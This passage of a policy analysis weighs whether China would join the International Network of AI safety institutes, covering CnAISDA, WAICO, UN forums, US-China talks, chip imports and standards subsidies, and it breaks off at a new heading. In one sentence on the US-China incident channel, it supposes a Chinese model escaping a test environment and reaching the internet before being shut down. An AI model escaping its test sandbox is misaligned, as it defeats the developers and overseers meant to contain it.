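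Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology who attended the 2026 conference in Shanghai, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), he writes that Shanghai builds much of the technical infrastructure for testing, while Beijing works on which risks to test for and why. China has spread responsibility similarly in semiconductors and biotechnology.

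This is a good reason not to treat CnAISDA's lack of staff as proof that China neglects safety, but it is weaker evidence that China is preparing for membership. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be evaluating its competitors. If CnAISDA joined the network tomorrow, its researchers could contribute a lot to joint tests of public models but could not promise access to unreleased ones.

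CnAISDA's contact with foreigners has mostly been through meetings. At the July 2026 conference it organised a closed-door evening on testing and standards, which more than 70 people attended. They included delegation members from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, which all belong to the International Network, and from the Netherlands and India. They discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards and what role safety institutes should play. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), published by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports all this but no joint project, and doesn't mention the International Network. It lists the same eight CnAISDA founders as in 2025.

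Some individual members have worked more closely with foreign partners. By mid-2025 Singapore had collaborated with BAAI on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the British institute had contacted Chinese organisations. American researchers have more reason to be careful because BAAI is on a US trade blacklist.

There is no public record of China applying to join the network. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote another part of the same report as Triolo, ranked what Chinese contacts at the conference wanted from the United States, and membership was not on the list. Several contacts, unprompted, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, perhaps linked to the UN. These were one visitor's conversations, and people in companies would naturally care more about trade restrictions than about a diplomatic seat. Still,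 one might expect someone to have mentioned membership if it were a priority.

On all four points in the table, the record fits low-cost representation better. But nobody seems to have invited China, which seriously complicates this reading. If Beijing expected a refusal, it had little reason to hire testers, and it might have made an enquiry that never became public. The record therefore counts against the idea that Beijing wanted membership badly enough to prepare for it without encouragement, but it can't show how Beijing would respond to a real offer.

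### What the scientists want and what the leaders want

Yao, Xue and Fu would probably welcome some of the commitments that foreign governments might ask for. Yao told the 2024 conference in Shanghai that AI was like a new and far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." In July 2025 all three signed the Shanghai Consensus, in which Chinese and foreign experts asked developers for safety assurances and governments for verifiable red lines. Tsinghua AIR (2026), a research institute at Tsinghua University, reports that Yao also attended a London meeting in April 2026 where scientists called for joint action against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse.

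For them, a verifiable red line would be an achievement rather than a concession. Their position is a little like that of Zhu Rongji, who used WTO membership to secure reforms he already wanted. A seat in the network could strengthen them at home by giving them foreign partners and a reason to ask ministries for more testing. But unlike Zhu, they do not run the government, and they also have national interests to defend. In the article that introduced CnAISDA, Fu argued that open-source models, a Chinese strength, had safety advantages over Western companies' closed models, and disagreed with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warnings about releasing powerful models openly.

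These experts' views are not official policy. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by an American research institute concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, lists warnings from Yao, Xue and Zeng alongside statements by Chinese leaders as evidence that China wants to coordinate. The leaders' statements deserve more weight because leaders can act on them, and some have become quite specific. At the July 2026 conference Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In September the minister of state security urged China to quickly establish a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

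Below the top leadership, the concern is less obvious. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Graylin's contacts said regulators still focused on politically sensitive content and that developers generally treated safety as a matter of compliance.

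Xi's speech makes it harder to argue that China's leaders talk about catastrophic risk only to please foreigners. But they have mostly acted on AI risk through other channels. At home they have relied on ministries and standards committees. In May 2026 Xi agreed to a government-to-government dialogue with the United States, as recounted in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), from Fu's own research centre, the Center for International Security and Strategy.

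If Chinese leaders are worried about losing control of AI, commitments that guard against it would be less of a sacrifice for them, and a seat might be enough to persuade them to agree. But China might adopt the same measures without an offer, and the network would then have given up a seat for something it would have got anyway. The best measures to request would be ones that Chinese leaders do not much mind but have no reason of their own to take, such as letting foreign evaluators repeat a Chinese safety test.

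CnAISDA could fill the seat, but it could not make that kind of promise on behalf of Alibaba or DeepSeek. The network would need a commitment from a part of the Chinese state with power over developers, such as the internet regulator or the State Council. Those institutions would gain much less from the seat than the professors at Tsinghua would.

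## China's alternatives to joining

By the end of 2026 China had three other ways to discuss AI with foreign governments: its own organisation in Shanghai, a new forum at the United Nations, and direct talks with the United States. China could join the International Network without leaving any of them. Under the acceptance inequality, these alternatives therefore weaken an offer of membership only where membership would duplicate what China already gets from them.

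### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xi promoted it later that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. WAICO had 38 members by mid-August, according to a South China Morning Post count cited in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

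Calling the signatories "members" is slightly loose, because signing is only the first step and the agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the text article by article. WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, building skills, encouraging open-source development, and aligning members' governance rules and technical standards. The agreement also has members address AI risks together, but none of the functions Magliveras lists involves testing models or obliges a member to adopt a particular standard.

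The members make decisions in a Council, which needs two-thirds of them present. They are supposed to decide by consensus, but if every effort to reach it fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. China therefore has no veto. If all 38 members voted, a proposal would need 26 votes, and 13 countries could block it. At the minimum attendance of 26, 18 votes would be enough. Magliveras is more worried about the early days, because with only three ratifications, two countries could meet and make decisions for the whole organisation.

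China's influence will probably come less from its vote than from its position as founder, host and the member with the strongest AI industry. Money may matter too, because whoever funds a training programme usually has a good deal of say over what it teaches. Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, but the Council can also accept contributions from governments, companies and individuals.

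A WAICO standard may not carry the legal weight of an ISO standard. WAICO is formally open to all states, but its Council approves applications. If the Council can reject applicants, WAICO might fail the WTO's test for an international body, as the dolphin agreement did in the tuna case.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 WAICO members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Of these, 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe, none of them in the European Union. The United States, Britain, Japan and India are not on the list. Kenya is the only listed country that also belongs to the International Network.

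SESEC also notes that most of these countries have limited technical capabilities. WAICO therefore gives China members that will listen to it and perhaps follow its lead, but few that could find a mistake in a Chinese test of an advanced model. Kenya could in principle tell other WAICO members how the network runs its tests, but it played only a small part in them and would presumably keep other network members' information confidential.

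Analysts disagree about how central rule-making is to WAICO. In the CEIAS collection *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová argues that it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a rule-making body. Blablová sees it mostly as a way to group projects China was already running with individual countries, which could also build support for Chinese positions at the UN and open markets to Chinese AI. Standards might then spread along with the models and equipment, without a document setting them out. Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, gives rule-making more weight. He expects members to get used to China's approach in WAICO and then promote it in more influential bodies.

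These views are compatible, and both suggest that WAICO replaces some of what a seat in the network would offer. China gets influence over how other governments regulate and buy AI, and recognition as a leader among developing countries. It may also gain commercially, although Chinese models are already spreading quickly without WAICO's help. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who contributed to the same collection, points out that developers who give their models away find it hard to charge much for them. China gets very little information from WAICO about testing advanced models, because the countries that know most about such testing did not join.

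### The draft American letter

WAICO's value to China depends partly on who joins, and in August 2026 the US State Department was preparing a letter that might deter some governments. Reuters, which saw a draft, reported in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) that the letter would warn countries they could not belong to both an American-led AI coalition and China's. The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of a June statement on AI opportunity (Tanner and colleagues include the United States in the 35).

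Pax Silica is a coalition of about two dozen signatories that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Kazakhstan, which has minerals the United States wants, was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

The draft warned against "duplicative initiatives" and added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", but it did not name China or WAICO. It was undated, and the State Department had not sent it by 19 August, when *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* appeared. The draft is therefore good evidence of what some American officials wanted, but it does not show that Washington had formally made its partners choose.

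By Baldwin's test, the letter would be a threat because its recipients already had the place they stood to lose. The threat might work on a country that needs American chips more than Chinese training. It would also fit Beijing's argument that the United States wants to split the world in two. Qi and Yin (2026) quickly called the plan a futile gamble in a Global Times article, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*.

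The letter would also make it harder for Washington to offer China a seat in the International Network. The network is separate from Pax Silica, but at least seven of its ten members belong to both. An administration that had told Kazakhstan to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO would find it hard to justify sponsoring China. Applying the same rule to the network would be a bigger obstacle, because China would have to leave WAICO to join. It would almost certainly refuse after spending a year persuading other countries to sign up.

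### A seat at the United Nations

Chinese officials say the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, repeated this in June 2026, according to China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to work on the governance of non-military AI: a 40-member scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

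The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, scientists and campaign groups. China is entitled to take part as a member state, so no other government can attach conditions to its participation.

The United States has kept some distance from both the UN's scientific panel on AI and the Dialogue. It strongly objected when the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). It attended the Dialogue in July, but at working level, and a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. This leaves China more room to lead there than in a network whose first meeting the United States organised.

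The consultations before the meeting were also encouraging for China. Tanner and colleagues report that the consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. China already offers training to developing countries and has made this training a priority for WAICO, so it can offer something many governments want.

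China can't do much with this influence yet, because the UN bodies do not make rules. The panel's chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva. They left out policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's work on the evidence. Magliveras sees no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI. The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and the panel's mandate runs for three years.

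WAICO also offers China limited recognition. At its launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That principle is reasonable for governing a technology that affects everyone, but a seat that every nation has does not single China out as one of the few countries able to test the most advanced models.

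The ITU is the UN agency whose work is closest to the network's. During the ITU's AI summit in Geneva in July 2026, CAICT, one of CnAISDA's founders, launched an initiative that asks organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and capacity to evaluate large models, according to Tanner and colleagues. The summit also included a workshop that built on benchmarking work in one of the ITU's study groups.

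If enough laboratories respond, China would lead an international testing group without needing an invitation. Such a group would be a more direct substitute for the network than WAICO is. So far, though, there is only an appeal for partners, and the institutes that test unreleased American models have little reason to share what they have learned from that work. Participants might gain common benchmarks without learning how experienced evaluators bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

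### Talking directly to Washington

China may get some of that knowledge from the United States. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Xinhua and the White House both announced the dialogue and the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the White House fact sheet. The White House referred to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

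These are the best-established parts of the agreement because both governments announced them at the time. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. For example, a Chinese model might escape from a test environment and reach the internet, but do no damage before its developer shut it down. American officials might expect to be notified of an incident that Chinese officials considered too minor to report.

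The exchange of testing methods is much less certain. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" on how to test the most capable models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). In the same speech, he said the two sides had agreed on the incident channel, so he probably chose the word "expect" for testing deliberately. Xinhua's September announcement did not mention testing.

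Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xi also called for both countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

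The next day Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The remarks in that report did not cover the exchange of testing methods or whether the dialogue round due in November had taken place.

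| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Agreed in September, with a meeting by November | Agreed in September, with a round in November | Agreed by both |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Agreed by both, but with no public definition of an incident |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent "expected" it on 10 November | Not in the September announcement | Expected by Washington |
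| Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed | Xi called for AI to stay under human control | An American account of a shared position |

If the exchange of testing methods does happen, it could be worth more to China than the same exchange in the network, because Chinese officials would be talking to the Treasury, one of the departments in charge of the government's early access to advanced models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order puts Bessent's Treasury in the lead, together with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. NIST, the parent of the American institute in the network, has only a consultative role.

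Much of the practical knowledge about testing is probably at NIST's institute rather than the Treasury, because the institute has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. American officials have good reason to be careful about what they share, because a test that shows how to draw a dangerous ability out of a model can help someone misuse it. They might discuss how to design an evaluation but withhold the questions.

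Regular meetings between the US and Chinese presidents, with AI on the agenda, already give China recognition that few countries get, as one of the two powers whose decisions matter most. Membership in a network of ten or eleven institutes looks modest by comparison. But this recognition depends heavily on the two leaders, and it could fade after a bad summit or an election. They are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that big disputes over AI chips and export controls remain.

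### What the alternatives leave out

| Part of a seat's value | WAICO | United Nations | Talks with Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Over members' rules and purchases | A voice in a forum without rule-making power, and a route for Chinese benchmarks through the ITU | Over American policy, if at all |
| Recognition | As a leader of developing countries | Little, since every state has a place | As an equal of the United States |
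| Information | Little about advanced models | Published reports and shared benchmarks | American testing methods, if the exchange happens |
| Commercial gain | Likely, through contracts and wider use of Chinese models | Possible, through ITU standards | None from the AI dialogue itself |

The alternatives probably make the International Network worth less to China than it was in November 2024, when neither WAICO nor the UN bodies existed. A Chinese official who wanted foreign governments to treat China as a leader in AI governance had fewer options then. By late 2026 the same official could point to an organisation with 38 members and a dialogue with the American government.

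Without joining, China may lack the other members' recognition, but it can still learn some of their test methods. The network publishes its guidance, and China can approach members one at a time. Singapore has already worked with a Chinese laboratory on attacking models to find their weaknesses. China can't easily get access this way to the discussions institutes have after running the same test and finding different results, where much of the learning happens. In the network's joint tests, for instance, evaluators discovered how often an automated judge disagreed with people only by comparing results across languages.

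The reply is stronger on recognition, if recognition means technical acceptance rather than diplomatic status. Suppose a Chinese company wants to sell an advanced model in Europe, and a laboratory in Shanghai has tested whether the model can help with cyberattacks. European officials would be more likely to rely on the result if their own evaluators had worked with the laboratory and checked its methods. A summit in Shenzhen or a vote in WAICO would not give them that confidence.

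The network's existing members compare testing methods but have not yet agreed to accept each other's results. China would therefore be joining partly for a benefit that might come later, and its officials could reasonably wait to see whether it does. If the members did begin to rely on each other's tests, China's alternatives to joining would look much less adequate.

WAICO could also make a seat in the network more useful to China. WAICO's members will need help choosing and testing models, and a Chinese institute that had worked with the British and Japanese institutes would have more to teach them. Beijing might like connecting the two groups. The network's members might be less comfortable with that role, since China could present their methods as its own or leave out the parts it found inconvenient.

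A more immediate difficulty is that Beijing accepted an incident channel in the September agreement without getting any membership in return. The network's members can therefore hardly expect a general promise to report incidents in exchange for a seat. They would have to ask for something the channel still lacks, such as a shared definition of a serious incident and a deadline for reporting it.

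## Whether rule-writing seats are worth more to Beijing than material benefits

The United States could offer China chips or lower tariffs in return for safety commitments, instead of a rule-writing seat. The case for a seat is that Beijing should concede more for it than for a material benefit. Chinese leaders say that China should have an equal part in writing the rules for AI, and the state spends money and effort to get one. They are also wary of depending on foreign technology, so on this view they will not give up much for American chips.

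There is good evidence for each premise. The conclusion is harder to support, mainly because China can want to help write the rules and still want chips or tariff cuts more.

### What Chinese leaders ask for in public

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Chinese initiative on AI governance. Its text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries and opposes "exclusive groups" that hinder other countries' AI development. A ministry spokesperson presented the initiative as a blueprint for international rule-making, according to China Daily's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023). A few weeks later, an official at China's internet regulator proposed using it as a guide for writing standards, SESEC reported.

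The 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, goes into more detail. One point supports the work of the ITU, ISO and the IEC. Another, on helping developing countries, suggests platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. None of the 13 points mentions the International Network, though it might one day offer something similar. In a July 2026 keynote speech, which Xinhua published as *Full text* (2026), Xi asked countries to coordinate their "governance rules and technical standards" and to form a global framework soon.

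Beijing probably means these public statements. They are easy to make, but Chinese leaders have been making them for nearly three years, and they influence what lower-level officials work on.

But China also asks for material benefits in the same texts. The 2023 initiative opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which is how Chinese officials usually describe sanctions and export controls. The 2025 plan calls for removing technology barriers six points before it addresses standards. In his speech, Xi objected to countries overstretching the idea of national security, a complaint Chinese ministries regularly make about American chip controls. Even the objection to exclusive groups is about being kept from developing AI, and only indirectly about being kept out of meetings.

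The requests in the texts are also mostly for a greater voice for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. China could get both without joining a network of ten institutes.

### What China spends on standards

China's 1989 law on standards encouraged the adoption of international standards. The 2018 version also requires the state to promote participation in international standards work, according to SESEC's *China in International Standardization*.

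Much of the money for standards work comes from local governments. SESEC's *Translation of the National and Association Standard Subsidies for Various Provinces* (2025) covers schemes in 21 provinces and cities. An organisation that leads the drafting of an international standard can receive 150,000 yuan in Inner Mongolia, up to 500,000 in Yunnan and up to 1 million (roughly $150,000) in Fujian. One development zone in Shanxi offers 10 million yuan. The schemes cover standards in general, not just AI, and some have expired.

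These schemes generally pay more for an international standard than for a national one. Inner Mongolia pays 1.5 times as much, the city of Dalian 2.5 times, and the zone in Shanxi 10 times. Local officials evidently think influence abroad deserves an extra reward.

The effort has given China a very wide presence in international standards bodies. ISO's secretary-general said in 2025 that about 99 percent of its technical committees included Chinese experts and that China led around 10 percent, according to China Daily. *China's Evolution in International Standardization*, a presentation by the consultancy Compass Lexecon, puts the number of published IEC standards that China had proposed at 62 in 2012 and 368 in 2021.

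China's subsidies for standards work are good evidence that it values influence over standards, but weaker evidence that it values a seat in the International Network. They reward work on standards that can affect trade, mostly in bodies China already belongs to. CnAISDA, which would presumably fill China's seat in the network, has no known budget of its own.

The sums are also small compared with what Chinese companies pay for chips. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200 chips from the American company Nvidia cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market. That is about 750,000 yuan per chip, so a company in Yunnan that led an entire international standard would not receive enough to buy one.

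Comparing China's spending on standards with its spending on chips is a little unfair to standards, because standards work mostly takes engineers' time while chips are expensive for everyone. Spending depends on price as well as on how much the buyer wants something, so China's spending on standards also cannot show that it values writing rules more than computing power.

### The chips in Hong Kong

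The best evidence for the claim is that Beijing has mostly turned down Nvidia's H200 AI chip, a material benefit that Washington made available. The H200 is not Nvidia's newest AI chip, but Chinese alternatives do not yet match it. The United States barred its export to China until 2025, when the Trump administration, after trade talks with Beijing, allowed Nvidia to sell it to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the administration had approved sales to ten firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

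Beijing then restricted the purchases because it was trying to make China self-sufficient in technology, as Feng (2026) explained in *Game-changer?*. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month the Chinese government told several companies that they could buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August.

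By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Beijing reportedly wanted them to train models on the American chips and to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running trained models).

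Beijing seems to worry most about dependence. According to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that selling chips to China would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. Huang was trying to persuade Washington to allow the sales, but his argument also gives Beijing a good reason to refuse them.

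A seat does not create the kind of dependence that foreign chips do, because a Chinese data centre will keep running if other countries expel China from a committee. This advantage may be only partial, since the "closed-loop" AI ecosystem that a Chinese official described in December 2025 would use Chinese testing methods too.

The larger problem for the claim is that Beijing was asking for a different material benefit while it discouraged this sort of purchase. In August 2025 Chinese state media called the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, unsafe. At about the same time, Chinese officials were telling experts in Washington that they wanted looser export controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to The Financial Express' *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025). Chinese firms need this memory, which supplies data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy, to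 build processors of their own. Vice Premier He Lifeng's negotiating team had raised the controls in some of that summer's trade talks, according to UNN's *China wants the US to ease export controls on chips*. Both accounts rely on Financial Times reporting.

Imported H200s compete with Huawei's chips, while imported memory helps Huawei make more of its own. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) reports that China argued the controls hindered its firms from making their own AI chips. Beijing therefore prefers material benefits that make China less dependent later. Its reluctance to import H200s does not show that it would prefer a rule-writing seat to a benefit that reduces its dependence.

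### What Chinese negotiators ask for

Trade talks are a better test, because both sides have to decide what to ask for. In June 2026 Beijing said it would pursue American tariff cuts (Xu 2026, *China vows to pursue US tariff cuts while decrying ‘malicious’ trade acts*). Talks the month before had dealt with tariffs, other trade barriers and farm goods (Liu 2026, *Chinese Vice Premier to visit US for trade talks*). The year's first two summits produced a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions, among other agreements, according to Ng.

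Chinese officials have also objected when their AI companies lost customers. China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry protested in October after Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports that in a 6 November call between Vice Premier He and senior American officials, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions. None of these reports mentions a request to join the International Network.

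Ten days after the call, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. China's foreign ministry called this "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

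The protest looks odd from a government that was holding up 600,000 American chips in Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports a condition that may explain it: most of the H200s that each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing could then reserve the domestic market largely for Chinese chips while Chinese companies trained models on American ones abroad. If that was the plan, the November rule threatened the part that gave China computing power without much dependence on American chips at home.

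Alicia García Herrero thought that stopping further export controls was "very important for China", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Beijing could also threaten to resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had suspended until late November. There is no public record of China making a comparable threat, or offering a concession, over its absence from the International Network.

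This evidence has limits. Trade negotiators talk about trade, and a request for a seat would more likely come up in the new AI dialogue, which the public knows little about. Governments also tend to protest more loudly about losing something than about never having had it. The chip rule took away access that Chinese companies were using, whereas China has never belonged to the network. It would be fairer to compare the chip rule with an attempt to remove China from SC 42, which would probably anger Chinese officials too.

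Public statements may not match private priorities either. Beijing's account of the Shenzhen summit did not mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). It did mention Taiwan, Xi's key demand, which probably matters more to Beijing than rule-writing seats or material benefits.

Washington might also refuse to offer the chips that China wants most. John Moolenaar, who chairs the congressional Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule, saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Beijing may therefore only have to weigh a seat against tariff cuts and older chips.

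### How standards bring in money

Chinese companies often want a role in writing rules as a way to gain material benefits, although the claim treats the two as alternatives. On 8 April 2026 the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) held a meeting in Beijing about the difficulties AI companies were having abroad. More than 30 senior figures and experts attended, from research institutes and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi and SenseTime. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) reports that the problems included poor alignment with international standards and difficulty adapting to foreign rules.

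Huawei reported on SC 42, and CAICT reported on the ITU. Alibaba discussed work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, on how AI agents can work together securely. Participants concluded that standards had become critical for entering foreign markets, meeting their rules and having other countries accept Chinese technical results.

A shared standard can save a company from doing the same work twice. For example, China based part of its 2025 standard for AI risk management on ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard that Europe has also adopted. SESEC expects that a company could use much the same risk management process for Chinese assessments and for its obligations under the EU's AI Act. That makes it cheaper for a European firm to sell in China, and it should likewise help a Chinese firm in Europe.

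Patents are another possible source of income. Some standards require a technique that a company has patented, so anyone who makes a compliant product needs a licence. ISO, the IEC and the ITU ask the owners of such patents to license them on reasonable terms, but those terms can still be profitable. Suppose a Chinese company owned a patent needed to meet a standard for household robots, and charged 2 yuan per robot. If manufacturers sold 50 million robots a year, the company would earn 100 million yuan a year, a hundred times the largest subsidy in Fujian.

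AI standards have probably not yet produced much income from patent licences. Subjects such as terminology and data quality leave little to patent. According to Chen and Gu, six of the ten largest applicants for generative AI patents have their headquarters in China. But a patent brings in licence fees through a standard only if companies cannot meet the standard without using the patent. Standards on communications, video or computing hardware are more likely to produce such fees.

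China is also using standards to reduce its dependence on American chips. Six days after the meeting on foreign markets, more than 80 Chinese experts reviewed ten draft standards on chips and computing. Several dealt with making processors from different makers work together. One set out a common way to program them, which could make it easier for developers to stop using Nvidia's software. The experts strongly objected to that draft because it required more than many large chipmakers could deliver.

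These drafts were for use in China, but Chinese chips would be easier to sell in other countries that later adopted similar standards. China's 2025 action plan calls for a unified system of standards for computing power. Writing rules in this field is part of the same industrial policy that has kept the H200s in Hong Kong.

A seat does not necessarily bring in money. Companies can sell a model today without following the International Network's guidance, so a Chinese commerce official has a clearer reason to care about SC 42 than about the network.

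### Three hypothetical offers

A real seat combines recognition, influence and possible commercial gain, so if Beijing accepted one, outsiders would not know which of these it wanted. Three hypothetical offers separate these benefits. Each would require China to let foreign evaluators repeat one of its safety tests on a leading Chinese model.

| Offer | Recognition | Influence | Market access | What acceptance would suggest |
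|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seat with no vote | Yes | No | No | Beijing values standing for its own sake |
| Influence without public recognition | No | Yes | No | Beijing cares what the rules contain |
| Market access with no seat | No | No | Yes | Beijing wanted a seat largely to help Chinese firms sell |

Under the first offer, a Chinese institute would be named and photographed as a participant at the network's meetings, but it would have to leave before the members discussed a draft. If Beijing accepted a real inspection of a Chinese model in return, recognition would be a strong inducement and an easy one to supply. The Bletchley summit was a fairly similar case, since China attended and signed the declaration without gaining any power over rules. But signing required little of China, so Bletchley shows only that Beijing likes recognition when it has to give up almost nothing for it.

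The second offer would reverse this. The network would adopt a Chinese method for testing agents in Mandarin and never reveal where it came from. Chinese developers might be pleased, because their models would already do well on the test, but the foreign ministry would have nothing to announce. If Beijing refused, it would seem to care more about public credit than about the content of the rules.

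SC 42 is the nearest real case of influence without public credit, since a published standard does not name the country that led the drafting. China's heavy investment there suggests that it values influence even without much publicity abroad. However, Chinese participants do get credit at home. Yunnan's payments for national standards, for example, depend partly on how high an organisation appears in the list of drafters. Local governments also reward work on international standards, so subsidies may motivate some of the effort that appears to be aimed at influence.

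Under the third offer, European regulators would accept safety tests from approved laboratories in Shanghai, but China would have no say in how the network designed those tests. If Beijing agreed and lost interest in joining the network, its earlier complaints about exclusion would look mostly commercial. If it refused until it had a say, it might be because it cares about influence for its own sake, or because it worries that the other countries would later change the tests to keep Chinese models out.

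Chinese exporters were in a similar position before China joined the WTO. They already paid normal American tariffs, but Washington had to renew the arrangement every year. Membership made that access more secure and also gave China a voice in trade rules, so the case does not show which of the two Beijing valued more. Losing that access remains a worry. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, an American senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status, AsiaOne reported.

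None of these real events shows whether Beijing values rule-writing seats more than material benefits, because in each case China either gave up very little or gained several benefits at once. The network could learn more by trying a small version of the third offer, in which one member proposes to accept a Chinese laboratory's results on a single low-risk test. Beijing's reply would show whether it was content with acceptance or also insisted on helping to design the test.

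### Differences within China

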